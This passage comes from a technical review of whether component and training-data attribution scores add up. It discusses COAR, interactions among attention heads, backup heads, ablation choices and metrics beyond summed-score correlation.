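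COAR correlations on two further CIFAR-10 networks were 0.65 for a vision transformer and 0.85 for a one-layer fully connected network. The one-layer network would be expected to have the higher correlation, since its neurons do not feed into one another.

### How additive the networks are

COAR's correlation is a lower bound on the ceiling, so sums can explain at least 55% of the variance on ResNet-18 with 10% of the filters ablated. The remaining variance could come from interactions or from errors in estimating thousands of scores. The earlier approximation for least-squares regression roughly separates the two, and puts the ceiling at about 0.75 for ResNet-18, 0.73 for ResNet-50, 0.90 for GPT-2 and 0.83 for Phi-2, each at the ablation share used in fitting.

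By this estimate, interactions account for a little under half of the variance in the two ResNets, about a fifth in GPT-2 and about a third in Phi-2. COAR's correlation on ResNet-18 is almost at its ceiling, but much of Phi-2's shortfall comes from having fewer than two ablations per score. The approximation predicts that fitting ResNet-18 with a fifth of the ablations would lower the correlation by 0.06, close to the 0.05 drop that Shah and colleagues measured. If they penalized large coefficients, estimation errors would be smaller and the ceilings would be closer to the measured correlations.

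The GPT-2 results also show that the ceiling rises as fewer components are ablated. Scores fitted with 2.5% of the components ablated should match the average effects best at 2.5%, yet their correlation is higher at 1%, so the ceiling must be higher there.

A component's average effect also changes with the share of components ablated. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of ResNet-50 scores with 5% of the filters ablated and another with 10%. The 5% scores better predicted the effects of small ablations, while the 10% scores better predicted those of large ones, which is another sign that filters interact.

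These results cover only networks that still mostly work. Shah and colleagues removed small shares of the components because larger ablations damage the network. Removing 15% of the filters already lowered the ResNets' accuracy considerably, though removing the same share affected the vision transformer much less. The correlations therefore don't show whether effects would add up if half of the components were removed, as half of the training examples often are in tests of training-data attribution.

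### How much COAR gains from its fit to the test

COAR is fitted to the same kind of ablation that the metric uses, but its lead over leave-one-out is still evidence that filters interact. If filters had additive effects, leave-one-out scores would perfectly predict the effect of every joint ablation, and COAR could not beat them.

Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each ResNet-50 filter with all the others in place, while the test removes 1,136 filters at once. With a ceiling of about 0.73, leave-one-out's method factor is roughly 0.47, compared with 0.89 for COAR. COAR's lead over the gradient-based baselines is weaker evidence about interactions, because those methods may also estimate the effects of individual filters poorly.

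Several checks suggest that COAR does not depend on an exact match with the test:

- It stayed ahead of all the baselines when the test ablated a different share of the components.
- It stayed ahead of leave-one-out on ResNet-50 when fitted to a fifth of the data, or 20,000 ablations. Leave-one-out needs slightly more runs than that, one per filter.
- Scores that Shah and colleagues fitted while halving activations in ResNet-18 also predicted what happened when they set weights to zero.

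Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose eight ResNet-50 filters to remove. Removing them lowered accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with no loss of overall accuracy. Most of COAR's lead over leave-one-out therefore probably comes from learning how components behave when many others are missing, and that knowledge is useful beyond the metric.

### Attention heads in a large language model

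Butler and colleagues measured interactions among attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as three separate groups of 96 heads. From each group, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads. For each subset, they set the output of the group's other heads to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They then fitted ProxySPEX, their tree-based method, to the results and divided the variance of its predictions into linear effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers.

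The share due to interactions rose markedly in the deeper layers, mostly because of interactions between heads in the same layer. Composition across layers can't explain this, because heads in the same layer don't receive one another's output.

The ablation method may explain some of the interaction between heads. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues multiplied the layer's combined output by the inverse of the share of heads kept. With 16 of 32 heads kept, the factor was 2, and removing one more head raised it to 2.13. Each remaining head's contribution therefore depended on how many others in its layer were kept. They applied this rule at all depths, so it does not by itself explain why interactions grew with depth.

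Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a sparse linear regression, as a guide to pruning. They used each method to choose which heads to keep, then tested the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than LASSO in all three groups, for every number of heads kept. It also beat the best of 5,000 random choices. A linear fit keeps the heads with the highest scores even if two of them perform the same function, so the result suggests that additive scores lose information that matters for pruning, though it does not measure how much of the variance they miss.

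The contrast with COAR is smaller than it looks. Half of the heads in three layers is 48 of the model's 1,024 heads, or 4.7%, close to the 5% that Shah and colleagues used. But Butler and colleagues concentrated the removals in neighboring layers, which leaves fewer intact heads nearby. They also measured accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips from right to wrong, so it can show interactions that a margin would not.

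### Heads that take over from others

In language models, when one component is ablated, others often compensate, an effect known as self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads of Pythia-1B, a small language model, over a million tokens of text. For many heads in later layers, other components compensated for the ablation, but only partly, so the output still changed slightly.

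The best-studied example is how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads help produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changed the original margin of 2.57 between the two names by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

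A simplified case with one name mover and one backup shows what happens to the scores.

| Heads kept | Margin |
|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 |
| Name mover only | 2.5 |
| Backup only | 2.3 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing the name mover head alone lowers the margin by 0.2, because the backup head compensates for it. Removing the backup head alone does not change the margin. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0.2 and 0, which sum to a predicted drop of 0.2 for removing both heads, but the actual drop is 2.5.

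Regression on random ablations does only slightly better when few components are missing. With 5% ablated, both heads are missing in one subset in 400, and the best additive scores are 0.32 and 0.12. With half ablated, the best scores are 1.35 and 1.15, which add up to the full 2.5. COAR's high correlations when only a small share of components is ablated are therefore compatible with many such pairs of heads.

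The score of 0.12 is small, but it still distinguishes the backup from a useless head. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish the two. Their method removes the name movers, then ranks the other heads by how much their effects grow. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

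Whole groups of heads can interact in the opposite direction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of GPT-2 small's heads with their output on a prompt containing unrelated names. Replacing the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the margin by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. These effects sum to 6.19, but replacing all 144 heads lowered the margin by only 3.68, less than replacing the 26 alone. The other 118 heads therefore increase the margin when the 26 are intact, but push the output toward the wrong name when the 26 are replaced.

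The strength of the backup effect is less certain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. A different backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced outputs, while Gong and colleagues set them to zero, which may explain some of the disagreement.

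Backups may also be rare for some tasks. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search in four models for a second set of connections that could take over after the main ones were removed. The search found almost nothing, although it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### AND, OR and additive connections

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sorted the connections between components by how they combine. A circuit is the set of components and connections that perform a task. Researchers look for it by damaging connections one at a time in a run on the normal prompt, or by repairing them one at a time in a run on an altered prompt.

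If a component needs both of its inputs (AND), damaging either one has an effect, but repairing only one does not. If either input is enough (OR), the reverse holds. If the inputs add, damaging or repairing either one has an effect. Chen and colleagues therefore classified connections as AND if only the damage test found them, OR if only the repair test did, and additive if both did.

The AND, OR and additive labels were checked on GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR connections, removing one had little effect. For additive connections, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. AND connections usually joined components with different functions, while OR connections came from components with the same function.

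Additive connections contributed the most to the output, which fits the substantial additive share in COAR's results. But the number of each type depended on the search method, so the counts do not measure how additive the network is. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers, whereas methods that rank or optimize individual connections found far fewer OR connections.

The check on the additive connections is also imprecise. Chen and colleagues measured output changes by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the raw outputs. Two equal effects that add exactly would produce about four times the divergence produced by either one alone, so a "much larger" effect could include some interaction.

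Some heads fit none of the three types. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a backup head that lowered the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 when the name movers were missing.

The circuit evaluations by Chen, Gong and Vaidyanathan and their colleagues use scores to rank or select components, then measure the effect of ablating a whole set. They do not sum the scores, so they make no additive prediction, but choosing the highest-scoring components can still leave out a backup whose score is near zero.

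Some circuit benchmarks also contain few interactions. InterpBench includes small transformers that the Tracr compiler builds from written programs. In 99 of the 129 programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, no component's effect depended on whether the rest of the model was processing the normal or the altered input. Good results on such models are weak evidence that additive scores will work on trained models.

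### How the choice of ablation changes interactions

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, mean ablation uses its average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. They studied language models that judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements with opposite answers. If a component's activation averages m over the pair and changes by Δ from the tested statement to its partner, setting it to v gives a dose of

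λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The dose is +1 for the normal activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's activation.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the activation to 0 gives a dose of −2 for the true statement, which overshoots the partner's value. The dose for the false statement is +2, so the same ablation strengthens the neuron's normal signal. If the dataset average is 2, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for both statements, but it can give doses far from 0 for other pairs.

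Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components responded to different doses. For 68 of 81 components across four models, the later component's effect on the answer followed a straight line between doses of −1 and +1:

effect = constant + γλ.

The interaction is γ(λ − 1), the change in this effect from its value at the normal dose. Using the partner's activation therefore produces twice the interaction that using the midpoint does. The response leveled off beyond a dose of −1.

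γ was negative for 52 of the 68 components, so they supported the answer more, or opposed it less, as the earlier component's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looks like self-repair is an existing opposition that the ablation releases, at least in this task and in seven of GPT-2 small's heads. Under either explanation, the two components interact.

How much the heads appear to interact also depends on the prompt that supplies the replacement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of damaging each one in a normal run, and again by the effect of restoring each one in a run on an altered prompt. These rankings correspond roughly to the two ends of the marginal-contribution curve, t = 1 and t = 0, and would agree if the heads did not interact. Their correlation was 0.92 when the altered prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it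 used unrelated names. Restoring one name mover on its own raised the margin by 2.58, but removing it from the intact model lowered the margin by only 0.29.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that such interactions are limited by how far the replacement moves the activations, and that they vanish if the rest of the network is linear over that range. This helps to explain why COAR's correlation held up better when Shah and colleagues halved activations in ResNet-18 than when they zeroed them. With halving, it stayed above 0.75 for most ablated shares between 1% and 40%, while with zeroing it had fallen to 0.68 at 15%. Close to the intact network, halving activations instead of zeroing them halves each component's own effect but quarters the interaction between two components, so the ratio of interaction variance to additive variance falls to about a quarter of its value under zeroing.

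## Metrics that score joint predictions, and the case for keeping the sum

Gentler or smaller removals allow less interaction, but they don't help someone who wants to predict the effect of a large removal. Modeling the interactions also doesn't improve a method's score on the metric. Researchers have four main alternatives to reporting the plain correlation of sums.

| Test | What the method must supply | Main cost | What the test can miss |
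|---|---|---|---|
| Compare predictions for whole subsets with outcomes | a prediction for any subset | enough observed subsets to fit interactions | errors of magnitude, if the measure is rank correlation |
| Correlate sums and report the ceiling beside the score | one score per unit | extra model runs to estimate the ceiling | which units interact |
| Predict chosen joint removals, or recover known interactions | predictions for those removals, or interaction scores | one outcome per removal, or a planted task | accuracy on other subsets |
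| Delete units in ranked order | a ranking | a search for the best and worst orders | the size of each unit's effect |

### Predictions for whole subsets

The most direct alternative to summing scores is to have the method predict the outcome for each test subset, then compare these predictions with the real outcomes. On the planted eight-group task, this roughly doubled the nonlinear models' rank correlations. Heidari and colleagues point out that rank correlation still ignores magnitude.

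Suppose four removals lower an output by 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a method predicts drops of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The Spearman and Pearson correlations are both 1. The explained variance, R², is −3.9, so predicting the average drop every time would be far more accurate. Anyone who used these predictions to decide whether a removal is safe would underestimate the damage tenfold.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, report both Spearman correlation and R² for this reason. They predicted how the loss on single test examples changes when random groups of training examples are removed. For a logistic regression with 30% of its training data removed, summed influence functions already ranked the groups accurately. Multiplying each group's sum by one fitted factor made the predicted sizes of the loss changes more accurate, with a median R² of 0.891.

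A fuller correction splits each removed group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients and fits a separate factor for each cluster's total influence, using the curvature of the removed examples' loss. An ordinary sum gives both clusters a factor of 1. The correction raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945. For an image network with 1% of its data removed, R² rose from 0.965 with one factor to 0.975 with two. Choi and colleagues used as their reference the solution to a related problem that penalizes departures from the original model's outputs and parameters. They did not retrain the models, so the figures don't show how well either method predicts retraining.

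They also found that, in all three of their settings, the squared error of the sum tended to be larger for groups whose members had more varied scores. This variation can serve as a warning sign, and checking it needs no extra training runs. Two examples with scores of +5 and −5 have the same sum as two examples with scores of 0, but the prediction for the first pair depends on two large effects cancelling.

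### What a method must output

A method can make direct predictions by adding interaction terms to its scores. *Faith-Shap* (2022) extends Shapley values this way, with a term for each unit, each pair and so on up to a chosen order. Its prediction for a subset is the sum of the terms whose units are all present. The terms minimize a weighted squared error over all subsets. They must fit the empty and full sets exactly, and among the other subsets, those with about half the units get the least weight. With only single-unit terms, the result is the ordinary Shapley values.

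For the function that succeeds if units (1 or 2) and (3 or 4) are present, solving this problem up to pairs gives 0.3 for each unit, −0.7 for each redundant pair and +0.3 for each of the other four pairs. For subsets of two units, the fit predicts −0.1 for the two that fail and 0.9 for the four that succeed. These predictions have a correlation of 1 with the outcomes, while summed Shapley values have no defined correlation on the same subsets. The fit is imperfect on other subsets because the function also contains larger interactions. For example, the fit predicts 0.3 for a single unit, which always fails.

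With 1,000 units there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million triples, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs. A few hundred retrained models can't determine a coefficient for each, so methods have to assume some structure. SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that only a few interactions matter. Heidari and colleagues write a CP tensor network as a sum of R products, which has 2dR parameters for d units, or 16,000 when d = 1,000 and R = 8.

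Heo and colleagues' influence functions include pair terms but do not require listing the pairs. The pair terms for a whole group add up to ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the sum of the members' estimated parameter shifts and H is the curvature matrix of the test loss, so one vector per example is enough.

A fitted model of subsets, or surrogate, can also do worse than a sum if it has an unsuitable structure or too little data. On the planted task with 24 groups and 256 observed subsets, the linear model's error was 0.75 of the outcome's variance. Two tensor networks had errors of 0.47 and 0.49, but the error of a third, tree-shaped network was 0.95. In another test, Heidari and colleagues varied which of eight worked examples appeared in a language model's prompt. With 32 observed subsets, the tensor train's error was 2.02 and the linear model's was 1.14, both worse than predicting the average. With 128,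 the tensor train's error fell to 0.46 and the linear model's rose to 1.27. So a poor direct prediction is weak evidence that interactions are absent.

Another option is to learn a scoring rule for groups. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, train a text encoder, AirRep, that gives each training example a similarity sᵢ to the test example. The score of a subset S is a weighted average:

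f(S) = Σ wᵢsᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(|sᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(|sⱼ|),

where both sums run over the examples in S. Adding an example changes every other example's weight, so f is not a sum of fixed scores.

To train the encoder, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each. The encoder learned to rank these subsets for each test example rather than match exact values, because they mainly wanted to know which group has the most influence. Rank correlation suits such a method, whereas R² would penalize it for errors in scale, which it was not trained to predict.

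The AirRep paper calls its evaluation metric the LDS, although AirRep's score is not additive. Across four datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.26 for AirRep and 0.18 for the best gradient-based method. A version of AirRep that took a plain average reached 0.20. All the test subsets for a dataset had the same size, so a plain average ranks them exactly as a sum would, which makes this version an additive method.

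Sun and colleagues trained the encoder together with the weighting, so the gain from 0.20 to 0.26 does not come only from modelling interactions. Applying the weighting to existing scores without training brought only marginal improvements. The weights depend only on each example's similarity to the test example, so two copies of one document get the same score as two different documents that are equally similar to it. AirRep therefore accounts for a few strong examples dominating a group, but not for duplicates.

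### The ceiling beside the score

Researchers can also keep the sum and report an estimate of the ceiling. The table shows three invented cases with the same Pearson score. The method factor is the score divided by the product of the ceiling and the noise factor.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson score | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ceiling | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Noise factor | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
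| Method factor | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.96 |

For model A, the attribution scores are almost the best possible, and only a method that predicts interactions could do much better. For model B, the effects of removals are nearly additive, but the scores are poor. For model C, the scores are also almost the best possible, but the outcomes come from too few training seeds.

The sums can predict poorly even when the method factor is high, as in model A, where they explain only 20% of the variance. The raw score measures how well the present list of scores works, and the ceiling shows whether a better list could help.

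When there are few enough units to observe every subset, the best additive fit determines the ceiling. Heidari and colleagues report 1 − R² for this fit as a "non-additivity index". With more units, researchers can fit a regression to random removals or estimate the residual from models trained on overlapping subsets. Direct prediction helps separate interactions from noise. If a linear fit stops improving at an R² of 0.50 and a nonlinear model reaches 0.80 on the same new subsets, interactions account for at least 0.30 of the variance, since no model can predict noise.

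The estimate takes little compute for input features and components, but for training data it can require thousands of training runs. It applies only to one output, one retention fraction and one way of removing units. When the ceiling is close to zero, small errors in it change the method factor greatly, so averages of that factor over many outputs can be unstable.

### Chosen removals and known interactions

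Tests on random subsets can provide little information about a particular deletion, so a researcher who cares about one kind of removal can test it directly, perhaps with only a few dozen retrained models. For the planted task with 24 groups, Heidari and colleagues tested 24 single removals as well as the removals of whole sources.

A single removal has almost no effect in this task because other groups supply the same relation. With 1,024 observed subsets, the linear model's typical error on single removals was 1.18 in log-probability, compared with 0.56 for a baseline that used only the number of groups kept. The tree-shaped tensor network's error was as low as the baseline's because it predicted little change, which happened to be right. It predicted random subsets less accurately than the linear model.

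Recovering planted interactions is another separate ability. On the task with 12 groups, the kernel model was poor at identifying the useful triples, with an average precision of 0.089, yet each of its top three recommended subsets of four groups contained all the required relations. On the task with 24 groups, the tensor train had the lowest prediction error, but its top recommendation was complete for only eight of ten chains, compared with ten of ten for the kernel and polynomial models. This comparison used one training seed. Success at one use did not guarantee success at another, which supports testing a model on its intended use.

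### Deletion in ranked order

Deletion tests avoid the sum by using only the order of the scores. The researcher removes features one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and averages the drop in output over all the steps. This average is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the range of possible values depends on the model. The table gives this range for the paper's four small models, each with four features and an output of 1 on the full input. The last two columns add the result of ranking features by their exact Shapley values.

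| Model | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Shapley ranking | Shapley ranking, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Weights 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.7 (1 or 2) + 0.3 (3 or 4) | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.7 (1 and 2) + 0.3 (3 and 4) | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Interactions shift the range of possible scores, so they still affect the score when the sum is dropped. A score of 0.65 is the worst possible for the AND model but impossible for the OR model. The two linear models also have different ranges, because one relies mainly on a single feature.

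Edin and colleagues normalize the score so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. This makes the ranges comparable but doesn't make rankings from Shapley values optimal. In the AND model, features 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 0.35, so following the ranking means removing both first. The second removal has no effect, because the first has already eliminated the pair's contribution of 0.7. The best order removes one feature from each pair before the rest.

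They measured the ranges for language models that classify text. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalization changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods. Across five datasets, the Kendall correlation between raw and normalized rankings was as low as 0.25 for models, but at least 0.81 for methods. The ceiling on summed scores can similarly distort comparisons between models while leaving the order of methods unchanged for any single output.

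Finding the exact range means trying every order of the features, so Edin and colleagues approximate it with a search that keeps only the most promising orders. For a text of 100 words, the search took about a minute on one graphics processor when five orders were enough, but models trained on AG News needed 1,000 orders. Edin and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that some of these models' features have an effect only when removed together.

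### When single scores are enough to choose data

Choosing training data is another use that requires only a ranking. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2026) compares the performance of the k highest-scoring examples with that of the best possible set of k. Duplicates can make the highest-scoring set arbitrarily bad by this comparison, even when the scores are exact.

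Suppose a dataset contains three copies of an example worth 1 and three copies of each of three other examples worth 0.9 apiece, where extra copies add nothing. Each copy's Shapley value is a third of its example's worth, so the three highest scores all belong to copies of the first example. Choosing those three gives a total of 1, but the best choice of three gives 2.8. Leave-one-out gives every copy a score of zero, so selecting by that score is random. Greedy selection, which recalculates the value of each remaining example after every choice, finds the best set here.

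Patel and colleagues prove guarantees for selecting examples by score, which are stronger when there is less redundancy. They assume that adding data never hurts and that an example's added value never grows as other examples are added. They measure redundancy by the curvature κ, the largest proportional drop in any example's added value when it is added last instead of first. The k examples with the highest leave-one-out scores achieve at least 1 − e^(−(1−κ)) of the best possible value, and the k with the highest Shapley values achieve at least 1 − e^(−(1−κ)²). For κ = 0.5, these guarantees are 39% and 22%. With exact duplicates, κ = 1 and both guarantees fall to zero. The bounds are conservative, since at κ = 0 effects add and either ranking finds the best set, but the formulas guarantee only 63%.

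Complementarity violates the second assumption. A classifier that learns a threshold on a line predicts the same label everywhere until it has an example from each side, so the first example from the missing side brings a sudden gain. Patel and colleagues prove that such violations become small for this classifier once it has a large random core of examples, and they observe the same trend in a logistic regression and a small image network. They also construct tasks with hidden thresholds on which no procedure, even one that adapts after each choice, comes within a constant factor of the best set.

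Patel and colleagues show that one score per unit can still encode any chosen set if its members get high scores and the rest get negative ones. The problem in the example with copies is therefore how Shapley values and leave-one-out compute their scores, not the use of one score per unit. But scores built to encode one set would not predict the outcomes of other sets. Patel and colleagues advise removing duplicates, making sure the data cover the relevant cases, and only then choosing by score, perhaps scoring clusters or sources instead of single examples. In the example, merging the copies leaves four units with additive effects, and the three with the highest scores give the best total, 2.8.

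### The case for additive metrics

An additive metric tests the scores in the form that people use. Sarpong and Commey describe feature attribution as one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users, who ask which features mattered and by how much. A reader can look through 20 scores but not the 190 pair terms that go with them. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note a frequent tension between describing a model's decision process accurately and keeping the explanation easy to understand. If users see only single scores, they don't get the information that summing discards, and a metric that credits hidden interaction terms would overstate what they receive.

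Subhash and colleagues also point out that a list of attributions doesn't by itself provide a way to predict an output. The researcher has to supply a rule, and a sum is only one choice. But using the same rule for every method makes the results comparable. Most methods output only single scores, so a metric that required direct predictions would exclude them. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction tests compare only models fitted to observed outcomes, and that comparing these models with gradient-based methods would need a separate protocol.

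Correlation also allows comparisons between scores with different scales. LoGra, the best gradient-based method in the AirRep tests, rescales every gradient to length 1 before comparing examples. Its scores therefore don't estimate changes in loss, and an R² computed from them directly would mean little. Fitting a scale and an offset first would fix this, but would also remove much of the reason for using R².

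Additive models have fewer coefficients and often, though not always, need fewer observations. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on subsets of eight groups of news articles. With 128 observed subsets, KernelSHAP, a regression that estimates Shapley values directly, had a median relative error of 0.12, compared with 0.33 for Shapley values computed from the best tensor network. Modelling every interaction first can be unnecessary if only single scores are needed. For predicting whole subsets, however, a tensor train was more accurate than a linear model in a test with 500 candidate examples, four of which appeared in each prompt for a set of arithmetic problems. When fitted to 400 prompts, the tensor train had a typical error of 0.29, compared with 0.33 for the linear model. With 800 prompts, the errors were 0.28 for the tensor train and 0.29 for the linear model.
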